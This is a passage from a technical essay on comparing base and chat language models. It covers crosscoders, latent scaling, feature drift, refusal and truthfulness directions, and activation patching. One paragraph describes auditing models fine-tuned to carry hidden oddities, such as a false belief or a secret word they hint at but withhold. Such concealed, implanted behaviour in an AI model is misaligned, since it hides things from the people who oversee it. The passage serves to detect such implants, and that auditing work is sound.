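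The dictionary that is easiest to interpret has three latents for this concept, a shared one for the six common tokens and one exclusive to each model for its two extra tokens. But two latents can give the same reconstruction, with a chat-only latent covering all eight tokens on which the chat model uses the concept and a base-only latent covering the base model's eight.

| Solution | L1 penalty, in units of μ | Active latents, summed over the ten tokens |
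| --- | --- | --- |
| Three latents | 6 × (1 + 1) + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 16 | 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 |
| Two latents | 8 × 1 + 8 × 1 = 16 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both solutions because it adds up lengths and doesn't count latents. The two-latent solution also frees a place in the crowded dictionary. If training converges to this solution, the crosscoder has a chat-only latent with a perfect score of 1, although the base model uses the concept on six of the eight tokens where that latent is active.

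A crosscoder can split a concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent without increasing its training loss, even when both models use the concept on exactly the same tokens. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their trained crosscoder. Several base latents together can also reconstruct what a single chat-only latent represents.

### Testing a latent against the base model's activations

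To check a chat-only latent, they take its chat direction and measure how much of that direction is present in the base model's activations on the tokens where the latent is active. They call this latent scaling. For each model, it finds the multiplier β that makes the latent's contribution fit the activations as closely as possible. Write *y* for the vector to be explained on token *i*, *f* for the latent's strength there and *d* for its chat direction. Minimising the squared error gives

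$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d\cdot y_i)}{\|d\|^2\,\sum_i f_i^2}$$

For a direction of length 1 and a latent that is either off or on at strength 1, β is the average amount of the direction in *y* when the latent is on. If the chat model has the concept at size 1 on all ten tokens where the latent fires, β is 1. If the base model has it at size 1 on three of those tokens and lacks it on the rest, β is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if the base model has the concept at size 0.3 on all ten, so β doesn't show whether the concept is rarer or weaker in the base model.

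The base model's β is hard to interpret on its own because superposition lets unrelated features lie partly along the same direction. The test therefore uses the ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's, which is near 0 when the concept is specific to the chat model and near 1 when both models have it equally.

Minder and colleagues calculate this ratio on two parts of the activations, one for each problem. If complete shrinkage has removed the base direction, the concept should remain in the base model's reconstruction error, so the error ratio uses the errors as *y*. They leave the latent being tested out of both models' reconstructions, because otherwise its contribution would never show up in the error. If latent decoupling has occurred, other latents have already rebuilt the concept, so the reconstruction ratio uses the reconstructions as *y*.

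In the invented shrinkage example, the concept has size 1 in the chat model's error and 0.3 in the base model's, so the error ratio is 0.3. The base reconstruction contains none of the concept, so the reconstruction ratio is 0. In the decoupling example, also invented, the base-only latent rebuilds the concept on six of the eight tokens, which gives a reconstruction ratio of 0.75 and an error ratio of 0.

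A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Each of the two invented latents fails on the ratio designed to detect latents like it.

For comparison, Minder and colleagues also computed the ratios for a sample of shared latents. Many of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the same range as the shared ones, and some had error ratios of around 0.5. A stricter cut-off on decoder norm difference wouldn't have fixed this, because the hundred latents with the lowest error ratios were scattered through the ranking by norm difference and many of them would have been thrown out.

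The fault also appeared in Kissane's crosscoder, so it wasn't specific to their own training run. Error ratios there were even higher, and 17.7% of the 265 chat-only latents fell within the central 95% of the range for shared latents. Other chat-only latents were clearly distinct from the shared ones.

The ratios also help explain why exclusive latents activated about ten times as often as shared ones in Anthropic's 2025 work. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, chat-only latents that activated more often tended to have higher error ratios (a rank correlation of 0.83). So the latents that activated most often, which looked least like new concepts, were also the most likely to be old concepts with an erased base direction. Competition for space in the dictionary may still explain part of the difference, since exclusive latents also activated more often than shared ones in the crosscoder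 that Minder and colleagues trained without the L1 penalty.

### Limiting the number of active latents

That second crosscoder uses BatchTopK, a rule that limits how many latents can be active without penalizing their size. During training, the program ranks every latent on every token in a batch by its strength times the summed lengths of its two directions. With a target of 100 active latents per token and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 100,000 highest values and sets the rest to zero, so one token can use 150 latents and another 50. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the crosscoder can process a text without comparing it with a batch.

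The BatchTopK loss doesn't penalize a direction's length, so the base direction in the shrinkage example keeps its length of 0.3. Its score is 0.85, below the cut-off for chat-only latents. BatchTopK also breaks the tie in the decoupling example in favor of the three-latent solution, which uses ten of the batch's places while the two-latent solution uses sixteen. That leaves six more places for representing other things. BatchTopK can only favor the three-latent solution if the dictionary has room for the third latent.

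In Minder and colleagues' comparison on Gemma 2 2B, both crosscoders had the same number of latents and a similar L0. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained more of the variance (about 88%, against 84%), so its cleaner result did not require worse reconstruction.

| Class | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

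Nearly all the chat-only latents are gone, and those that remain have error ratios close to zero and reconstruction ratios that don't overlap with those of shared latents. The decoder norm difference in this crosscoder also agrees well with the two ratios, so researchers can use it as a quick guide to chat-specificity.

The 134 are probably an undercount, however, because BatchTopK has a bias of its own. It selects latents by their total benefit across both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, a total of 1.2, over a chat-only latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, although the chat-only latent matters more to the chat model.

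They tried removing the bias toward shared latents by letting each model choose its own top latents. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them showed decoupling, and the number that passed both tests did not rise. They conclude that the bias helps keep out false chat-only latents. It may, but it can also keep out real ones. In synthetic tests by Jiralerspong and Bricken, the crosscoders that learned exclusive concepts late used BatchTopK.

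The cut-off of 0.9 reduces the count further. In the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 latents had both ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number that counted as chat-only. The L1 crosscoder had 13 such latents.

### False chat-only latents, pair by pair

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. Here a latent counts as false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6. This is more lenient than the test for chat-specific latents, so a latent that isn't false may still fail that test.

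| Models compared | Chat-only latents with L1 | False | Chat-only latents with BatchTopK | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version of it | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | – |
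| Two reasoning models built on Qwen 1.5B | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | – |

("Chat-only" in the last two rows means only in the further-tuned model.)

With the L1 penalty, between half and two-thirds of the chat-only latents in the three base and chat pairs are false. The rates with BatchTopK are far lower, though the Llama rates are based on few latents. Two false latents out of 17 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from a few per cent to a third.

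For Gemma, the L1 crosscoder still has more latents left than BatchTopK after subtracting the false ones, 1,044 against 133. Someone who wanted as many candidates as possible could reasonably start with an L1 crosscoder and filter it with latent scaling. But when Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 L1 latents with the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK latents, more of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold they tried.

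The Llama experiments also used a modified chat template. Some of Llama's template tokens have very unusual embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input), so the researchers replaced several of them with ordinary tokens such as line breaks. If Llama's chat-only latents fire on template tokens as often as Gemma's do, this change may have lowered Llama's counts.

The Qwen row compares two reasoning models rather than a base model and a chat model. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on text from its larger reasoning model. The second, Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, has had a long further round of reinforcement learning. The false rate of 98.3% shows how the L1 penalty behaves when two models differ only a little, not how many new concepts chat-tuning adds to a Qwen base model. The medical comparison also starts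 from an already tuned model, in this case a chat model.

In both of these rows, the paper reports a 0.0% false rate for the BatchTopK crosscoder, but that crosscoder identified no latents as new, so the rate is zero out of zero.

### What the confirmed latents respond to

To find out what the surviving Gemma latents represent, Minder and colleagues read the texts that activated each one, guessed its meaning, and tested the guess on new prompts they wrote. Pairs of similar prompts are the most informative. Each strength below is the latent's highest activation on the prompt.

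| What the latent seems to detect | Prompt with high strength | Similar prompt with low strength | Reconstruction ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A question about the model's own experience | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) | 0.43 |
| A request for information the model can't have | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) | 0.25 |
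| A request for a summary | A text to summarise (100.6) | The same text to critique (16.7) | 0.20 |
| A request for a detailed answer | A detailed recipe for apple cake (82.2) | A one-sentence recipe (0) | 0.08 |

Two other latents detect false statements by the user. One fires mostly on the statement, and the other more on the template tokens that follow it. Others respond to jokes, requests to rewrite something and requests that leave out necessary information.

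Several concern refusal, and they divide it up quite finely. One fires on a request for bomb-making instructions and stays at zero on three other sensitive prompts, including a hostile remark about French people. Another does the reverse with the bomb and the French, and appears to detect prejudice about groups. A third responds to all four prompts. A fourth fires after the model has refused, even when the researchers made up the refusal and the question was "Where is Paris?". (The paper's summary list gives two of the refusal latents different labels from its worked examples. The descriptions here follow the examples.)

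They then tested whether two of these latents affect behaviour by asking the chat model how to make cheese and adding each latent's direction to its activations on the question. With the latent for harmful requests, the model replied that it couldn't give instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for prejudice, at five times the intensity, its response began with an objection to harmful stereotypes before turning to cheese. Both responses then gave some help. The latents evidently influence the form of a refusal but don't fully control whether the model answers.

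Fifteen hand-picked latents out of 134 can't show that the rest are as clear. The researchers therefore had Llama 3.3 70B write an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it, then use the explanation to separate new activating texts from others on similar subjects. BatchTopK latents scored about equally well regardless of their ratios. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored significantly worse. This is good independent evidence that the ratios measure something real, because Llama was given only text and no information about the base model.

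"Chat-specific" is still a loose term. The latent for questions about the model's own experience counts as chat-specific with a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, meaning that the base model's reconstruction contains 43% as much of that direction as the chat model's does. Its error ratio is close to zero, as it is for all fifteen latents. The base model may well have a related concept, perhaps of being asked a personal question, that other latents represent.

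Some latents may also appear to be chat-only because of the chat template. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mostly on template tokens, and Kissane found that Gemma's template often breaks the base model. A latent could therefore be missing from the base model's activations because that model can't process the token properly, regardless of what the latent represents about the preceding question. However, the latents in the table above distinguish between questions that end in identical template tokens, so the chat model must hold information about what the user wants at those positions. The base model might hold similar information a few tokens earlier, on the words of the question, which a token-by-token comparison of activations would miss.

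### Objections and adjustments in 2026

Crosscoders remain in wide use. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes them as the standard tool for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken followed Minder and colleagues in using BatchTopK. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues did the same in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), citing shrinkage and decoupling as their reasons.

Kassem and colleagues nonetheless argue that BatchTopK prevents crosscoders from finding the effects of narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a model one specific thing. The relevant change affects few tokens and contributes little to the reconstruction, so BatchTopK keeps shared latents instead. The zeros in the table of false rates may therefore also mean that the crosscoder missed real differences. The medical version of Gemma must differ from the chat model in some way, yet none of the 13 latents with both ratios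 below 0.2 in that BatchTopK crosscoder reached the cut-off of 0.9.

Their alternative adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations, and allows only the non-shared latents to explain that difference. To strengthen the signal, they also have both models answer the same general prompts, then run each model over both sets of answers. They tried the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known oddity, such as a false belief or a secret word that the model hints at but won't say. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents with the most one-sided directions. Some of these directions brought out or suppressed the trained behaviour. Existing crosscoder variants, including BatchTopK, did not produce latents with comparable effects.

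The objection applies only partly to chat-tuning, because chat-tuning changes many things at once and BatchTopK did find interpretable latents there. But if developers also trained in a rare behaviour, such as refusing requests on one narrow subject, it would be as hard to find as the oddities in these test models.

The cut-offs are also a weak point because researchers set them by hand. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a conventional model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. It counts a feature as exclusive if its score is below 0.3 or above 0.7. At 0.7, the shorter direction can be 60% as long as the longer one. The concept in the shrinkage example, with a true score of 0.85, would be exclusive by that standard but not by Minder and colleagues'.

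*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sets the boundaries by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the distribution of the latents' scores. This removes one arbitrary choice, but it can't show that the groups are meaningful. The L1 crosscoder's scores also fell into three neat groups, and Minder and colleagues traced that pattern to the loss function. The 2026 study limits the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty, so it should avoid the worst of this problem, but a test like latent scaling would still be needed to confirm that.

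Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only the middle layers of small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and that they don't know how their results depend on the size of the dictionary or the number of active latents. The choice of layer may matter a good deal, because they cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning changed the upper layers most. Layer 13 of Gemma's 26 may therefore contain only some of what chat-tuning added. They also left the base-only and shared latents largely unexamined, though a shared latent with different directions in the two models could reflect an important change.

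A crosscoder can't distinguish a latent that chat-tuning created from one that already existed and now fires on different tokens. Latent scaling has the same problem, because it measures the base model only on tokens where the latent fires. If the base model has the direction but uses it on other tokens, both of its ratios can be close to zero.

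## Does chat-tuning create new concepts or use old ones in new contexts?

Crosscoders and latent scaling cannot show whether chat-tuning created a concept or led the model to use an existing one in new contexts. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation of their work and leave it as an open problem.

### Testing for drift with a base model's SAE

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that chat-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing latents fire, and rarely adds new ones. They call this change feature drift. Their evidence starts from the finding that SAEs trained on a base model often work on its chat model.

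The study covered six base and chat pairs, two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, at layers about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through each model. For each layer, the researchers trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on the base model's activations over 2 billion tokens of pretraining text. The SAE keeps the 100 strongest latents on each token. They then measured how much of the variance in activations the SAE failed to explain as they changed the text and the model.

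Unexplained variance rose by about 5 points when the base model processed conversations instead of pretraining text, and by another 2 to 3 when the chat model replaced the base model on the same conversations. Most of the total increase of 7 to 8 points therefore came from the change in text. For the Qwen2.5 SAEs, unexplained variance rose very little at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

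The split might have been different if the model had been changed before the text. Still, a loss of 2 to 3 points is small, which favours reuse. It doesn't rule out new concepts, because they may account for very little variance. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9 points better than the transferred SAEs, despite training on a quarter as many tokens.

A transferred SAE might also work because the two models' activations are nearly identical, in which case no latent needs to have moved. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on 10 million tokens of pretraining text and kept the tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle layers and 12.7% in the late layers (medians across the six pairs), so the activations were close on more than four-fifths of the text.

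They calculated two ratios on the diverging tokens. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat model's activations with the gap between the two models:

$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\text{mean of } \|a^{chat} - \text{SAE}(a^{chat})\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|a^{chat} - a^{base}\|^2}$$

A value below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat model's vector than the base model's vector is. The intersection ratio compares the sets of latents that fire in the two models, F_base and F_chat:

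$$\text{intersection ratio} = \frac{|F_{base} \cap F_{chat}|}{|F_{base} \cup F_{chat}|}$$

Across models and layers, the explained ratio ran from 0.3 to 0.7 and the intersection ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, an intersection ratio of 0.1 means they share about 18, and 0.5 means about 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude from the two ratios that chat-tuning changed which latents fire, because the base model's SAE can rebuild the chat model's activations but needs a different set of latents to do so.

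The ratios are weaker evidence than they look. An explained ratio of 0.5 means that the SAE's error is half the size of the gap between the models, so up to half of that gap could come from something the base dictionary can't express. Much of the error is probably ordinary inaccuracy that the SAE also has on the base model, but the ratio doesn't distinguish that inaccuracy from what the dictionary can't express.

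The intersection ratio is low partly because Galichin et al. kept only tokens on which the two vectors differ. An SAE that reconstructs both vectors well has to describe them with different latents or different strengths. Galichin et al. don't report the ratio for tokens on which the models agree. It would probably be below 1 there too, because the SAE always keeps exactly 100 latents and a tiny change in the activations can replace the weakest of them.

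### The refusal case

Their most specific evidence concerns refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier research found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Researchers calculate this direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones.

Galichin and colleagues looked for the chat model's refusal direction in the base model's dictionary. They picked the 64 latents whose strength rose most on harmful requests in the chat model, then found the combination of those latents closest to the refusal direction. They repeated this with 64 latents picked using the base model's activity.

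| 64 latents picked from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Share of its squared length explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chat model's activity | 0.51 | 26% |
| The base model's activity | 0.34 | 12% |

Only five latents were on both lists. When the researchers added the first combination to the chat model's activations, the model refused about half of a set of harmless requests, compared with fewer than 5% when they added the second. They conclude that refusal comes from latents the base model already had, which chat-tuning made responsive to harmful requests.

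A cosine of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. That is well above chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would reach a cosine of about 0.17. The other three-quarters is unexplained and could contain a new concept. The gap could also come from a flaw in the dictionary. Galichin and colleagues trained their SAEs on pretraining text, but they cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on a base model's activations could approximate the refusal direction if the training text included a lot of chat.

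The comparison between the two lists was also uneven. The researchers calculated the refusal direction from the chat model's activations at the end of the chat template. They picked the first list from the same model at the same position, so that list was likely to match better. They picked the second list from a base model that read the requests in a plain format without the template. Some of the difference between 0.51 and 0.34 may come from this difference in format.

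An overlap of five latents out of 64 is hard to interpret. It is roughly 80 times what chance would give, since two random lists would share about 0.06 latents on average (64 × 64 / 65,536). But five is low if the two models use the same concepts. Even then, the overlap could be low because a dictionary often splits one concept among several similar latents, and because a latent ranked 60th in one model and 70th in the other counts as a mismatch. Measuring how much the chat model's own list changes on a different set of harmful requests would help interpret the result.

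Base and chat models may not have a single refusal direction to compare. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four distinct directions that each produce a different style of refusal when added to a model's activations. Averaging activations over harmful requests mixes such directions in proportions that depend on the requests.

Minder and colleagues examined the same pair of models two layers earlier and found several refusal latents that counted as chat-specific. The two results need not contradict each other, because a drifted latent can also count as chat-specific.

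### Twin latents

If chat-tuning uses an old concept in new contexts, a crosscoder might represent that concept with two latents that point in the same direction, one for the old contexts and one for the new. Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in the crosscoder they trained with the L1 penalty. They compared the chat direction of every chat-only latent with the base direction of every base-only latent and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

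Some of these pairs are cases of latent decoupling, in which the two latents fire together. Twins that fire on different text are better evidence of drift, so Minder and colleagues gave each pair a divergence score:

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{tokens on which one twin is strong and the other weak}}{\text{tokens on which at least one twin is strong}}$$

"Strong" means above 70% of the highest strength that either twin reaches, and "weak" means below 30%. Suppose the highest strength is 10 and at least one twin exceeds 7 on 200 tokens. If the chat-only latent is strong while the base-only latent is weak on 90 of these tokens, and the reverse is true on 60, the divergence is 150/200, or 0.75. The score ranges from 0, when neither twin is ever strong while the other is weak, to 1, when one is always weak if the other is strong.

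About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired together. Minder and colleagues suggest that in those cases both models encode the concept the same way but use it for different things. This is the clearest sign of drift in the crosscoder evidence because it shows the same direction in both models and measures where each uses it.

The effect is also small, since the 109 pairs involve about 3% of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found no close twin for any of the 134 chat-only latents, even when they searched the shared latents. If those chat-only latents were old directions in new contexts, some should have had close twins. I would count this as evidence that they are new, though a twin could be missing because the dictionary never learned the old direction or because chat-tuning rotated it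 past the cut-off.

Shared latents show the opposite kind of change: they fire on the same tokens in both models, but their directions can differ. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand such poorly aligned features in Claude 3 Sonnet. In Gemma 2 2B, 90% of the L1 crosscoder's shared latents had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, but only 61% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's did, leaving about 24,000 whose directions differ noticeably. Some of this difference may be estimation error, since training provides little information about the direction of a latent that rarely fires.

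### Trying one model's directions in the other

Researchers can also test reuse without a dictionary. They take a direction from one model, add it to the other model's activations and see whether that model's behaviour changes.

The evidence for reuse is strongest for truthfulness. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated a truthfulness direction for each model by subtracting its average activation on false statements from its average on true ones. The directions for the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B were very similar. When each was used to classify statements as true or false based on the chat model's activations, their accuracy differed by less than 4 percentage points on each of six datasets. Adding either direction to the chat model's activations also changed its true-or-false answers by similar amounts.

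Du and colleagues tested factual knowledge by giving a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replacing one of the model's activations with the corresponding one from a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France". If the model's answer changed from false to true, that activation carried the relevant knowledge. The important layers and tokens were nearly the same in the base and chat models. Activations copied from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but activations copied from the chat model often failed in the base model. They conclude that chat-tuning kept the old representations of facts and developed new ones.

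Refusal gave a different result. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless requests after each model's refusal direction was added to it. The middle model had only supervised fine-tuning.

| Direction added | Base model refused | Supervised model refused | Chat model refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Base model's | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| Supervised model's | – | 100% | 98% |
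| Chat model's | – | – | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that chat-tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. The 8% result supports this conclusion, but the 85% result fits it less well, because the base model's direction made the supervised model refuse most harmless requests. However, the direction failed in both tuned models when the researchers used it to prevent refusals.

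Another team made the supervised model by tuning the same base model on the team's own data, so it isn't a checkpoint from Meta's training of the chat model. Even so, the refusal direction from one of the two tuned models worked almost perfectly in the other (98%, last column). If chat-tuning created refusal directions from nothing, there would be little reason for the same direction to work in both models. The base model may already have favoured that direction, even though the calculation on the base model's activations didn't find it.

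*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post by Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, supports this explanation. The base models they tested refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat models, and both refused 3% of harmless ones. A direction from the chat model could also control refusal in the base model. For Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, they conclude that chat-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism.

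Du and colleagues tested the same two pairs and found that the base model's direction worked poorly in the chat model. The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because one mainly moved directions from chat to base and the other from base to chat. A direction can influence behaviour only if earlier layers write it into the activations at the right moment and later layers respond to it. The base model's later layers apparently already respond to the chat model's refusal direction. Chat-tuning may instead have changed how reliably the earlier layers write that direction when a request is harmful, which would be drift.

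Backtracking in reasoning models shows the reverse. The base model produces the relevant direction, but its later layers don't turn it into backtracking. Ward and colleagues found that a direction taken from the base model caused backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model. A direction taken from the reasoning model also failed to cause it in the base model. As a control, they added random noise, which also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often, but the base model's direction had a much larger effect.

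| What researchers moved | From base to tuned model | From tuned to base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations that carry a fact (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B) | Almost always works | Often fails |
| Refusal direction (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B) | Works poorly | Works |
| Backtracking direction (Llama 3.1 8B) | Works | Fails |

In each row, something from one model works in the other, which favours reuse, but the transfer works much better in one direction. A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a difference in activation scale or prompt format could also cause the failure.

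The refusal result may depend on what the base model saw in pretraining. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports contrary evidence for LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT and so can't contain its refusals. But a reader of the post pointed out that the base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 did not train on unfiltered web text. In those models, chat-tuning may have reused a concept of refusal that the base model learned from other assistants' answers.

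### The Assistant's position among other characters

The most general concept that chat-tuning might add is the Assistant itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models answer questions as 275 different characters and averaged each model's activations over the answers for each character. In all three models, the direction along which these averages differed most ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. Each model's ordinary Assistant voice lay very close to the reviewer and consultant end.

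Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as a chat model's average activation when it responds in its ordinary voice minus its average activation when it plays characters. Moving the model's activations towards the Assistant end makes it more helpful and harmless, while moving them away makes it more willing to say that it is someone else.

Of the three models, only Gemma 2 27B had an open base version to compare. When the researchers ran the base model on the answers the chat model had written, the main directions were nearly identical. They infer that base models probably already have these directions from their pretraining text. Both models processed the same answers, so the result shows that the base model can represent the difference between a consultant and a ghost in text it reads, but not that it would use the direction when writing its own text.

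The Assistant axis is also present in pretrained models, where steering along it mainly promotes helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches, and suppresses spiritual ones. This suggests that chat-tuning reuses an existing direction, but the Assistant's behaviour is at least partly new, since the base model's version is a helpful person and the chat model's is an AI.

### What counts as the same concept

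Much of the dispute is about definitions. Galichin and colleagues identify a concept by its direction, so they treat a latent that keeps its direction but fires on new tokens as an old concept that has undergone "feature drift". A crosscoder identifies a concept by the tokens it fires on, so the same latent looks new. Lindsey and colleagues use "feature drift" to mean the opposite, a feature that fires on the same text while its direction changes from one layer to the next.

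The same evidence can support either answer, depending on how a concept is defined. Anthropic's poorly aligned shared features are old concepts if what matters is the tokens they fire on, and new ones if what matters is their direction. The twins that fire in different contexts are new by the first definition and old by the second. Steering adds a third definition, by which a concept is old if adding its direction has the same effect in both models. Backtracking is new by this definition, even though the base model has the direction. No experiment can settle which definition is right, but an auditor who wants to know when a model will refuse has good reason to care most about when a latent fires.

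Whether the base model ever uses a particular direction is a factual question. The table shows the result each method should give in three cases.

| What chat-tuning did | Base model's SAE on the chat model | BatchTopK crosscoder | Latent scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Created a new direction | Reconstructs it poorly | Chat-only latent without a twin | Ratios near 0 |
| Moved an old direction to new tokens | Reconstructs it well | Chat-only latent with a twin | Ratios near 0 |
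| Strengthened an old direction on the same tokens | Reconstructs it well | Latent with a score between 0.5 and 1 | Ratios well above 0 |

The base SAE and the twin search can distinguish the first two cases only if the dictionaries have learned the old direction. If the base model uses it only on rare text, such as legal correspondence in one language, the dictionaries may miss it, and a moved concept will look new. Researchers could run the base model on much more varied text and look for tokens where the direction is strong. Finding such tokens would show that the direction is old, but it could still be old if they find none, because they may not have searched the right text.

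We also can't determine where a new direction came from using only the two released models, even with perfect dictionaries. Suppose the base model has a latent for turning down an invitation, and the chat model instead has one for refusing a dangerous request, at an angle of 60 degrees to the old one (a cosine of 0.5). Chat-tuning could have reused the old direction, rotating it step by step while the contexts in which it fired also changed. It could also have created the new direction separately while the old one faded. The base and chat models are the same in both cases. A checkpoint from halfway through chat-tuning could distinguish them if the old and new latents fired on different tokens, because it would contain two directions if the new one was created separately and only one if the old one was rotated.

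## How much of the difference between the models do these methods capture?

A chat-only latent may have little effect on the chat model's answers, whether it represents a new concept or an old one in a new context. Latents are learned because they help reconstruct activations, and some differences between two models' activations may never affect the output. Minder and colleagues therefore measured how well the base model's activations could replace the chat model's when modified using the latents they found in Gemma 2 2B.

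### Patching latents into the base model's activations

Both models read the same conversation, in which the chat model wrote the answer. For each token, the researchers take the base model's activation at layer 13 and add the chat directions of a chosen set of latents *S*, each multiplied by its strength on that token:

$$a_S = a^{base} + \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,d_i^{chat}$$

They replace the chat model's own activation with the result, and the chat model's remaining layers compute next-token probabilities from it. When *S* is the whole dictionary, they also remove the base model's reconstruction, so that the chat model's reconstruction replaces it.

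The KL divergence then measures how far these probabilities are from the ones the chat model normally gives:

$$D = \sum_t p_{patched}(t)\,\ln\frac{p_{patched}(t)}{p_{chat}(t)}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With the base model's activation patched in unchanged, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and D is 0.51. Adding some latents changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 and lowers D to 0.04, a reduction of about 91%.

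The starting point is a hybrid of the base model's first 13 layers and the chat model's last 13. Before any latents are added, it already includes whatever chat-tuning changed in the upper layers, so even a score of 100% would account only for differences that pass through layer 13.

Minder and colleagues ran the test on 512 conversations. The gap was more than three times as large over the first nine scored tokens of each answer (tokens two to ten) as over whole answers. Adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over those nine tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, although most of the latents that appear chat-only in the L1 crosscoder are not.

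The decoder norm difference picked out the latents that matter in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. The researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that scored highest on this measure and split them in half by score. The upper half, about 2% of the dictionary, closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of an answer, and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half of the chat-only latents did no better than the lower-scoring half, and sometimes worse. Ranking these L1 latents by latent scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

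### What the crosscoder leaves in its error

Each model's activation is the sum of the crosscoder's reconstruction and an error ε, so the difference between the models has two parts:

$$a^{chat} - a^{base} = (\hat{a}^{chat} - \hat{a}^{base}) + (\varepsilon^{chat} - \varepsilon^{base})$$

Only the first part comes from latents that a researcher can interpret. Minder and colleagues also tried adding only the second part to the base model's activations. This closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents did over full answers, but it did more than twice as badly over the first nine tokens.

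The two scores add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of a whole. If the KL divergence grew with the square of the remaining distance, for example, moving the activation halfway to its target would close 75% of the gap, and so would moving it by only the other half. The error result therefore shows that the part without any latents is enough, by itself, to produce that much of the chat model's behaviour over a full answer, but not that latents account for less than half of the difference.

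Even if a researcher correctly labeled every latent in the dictionary, an equally influential part of what chat-tuning changed would remain unlabeled, so the labels would not be a complete list of the changes. The list is most reliable for the first few words of an answer, which often determine whether the model refuses and how it addresses the user. It is less reliable for behaviors that develop later in the answer, such as dropping caveats over a long explanation.

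The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88% of the variance in activations, but the remaining 12% could hide a substantial part of the difference between the base and chat models. If two activation vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.95, the squared length of their difference is only 10% of the squared length of either vector.

### The tokens around the message

About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, so Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on those positions. They ran the patching test without any latents, using the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else.

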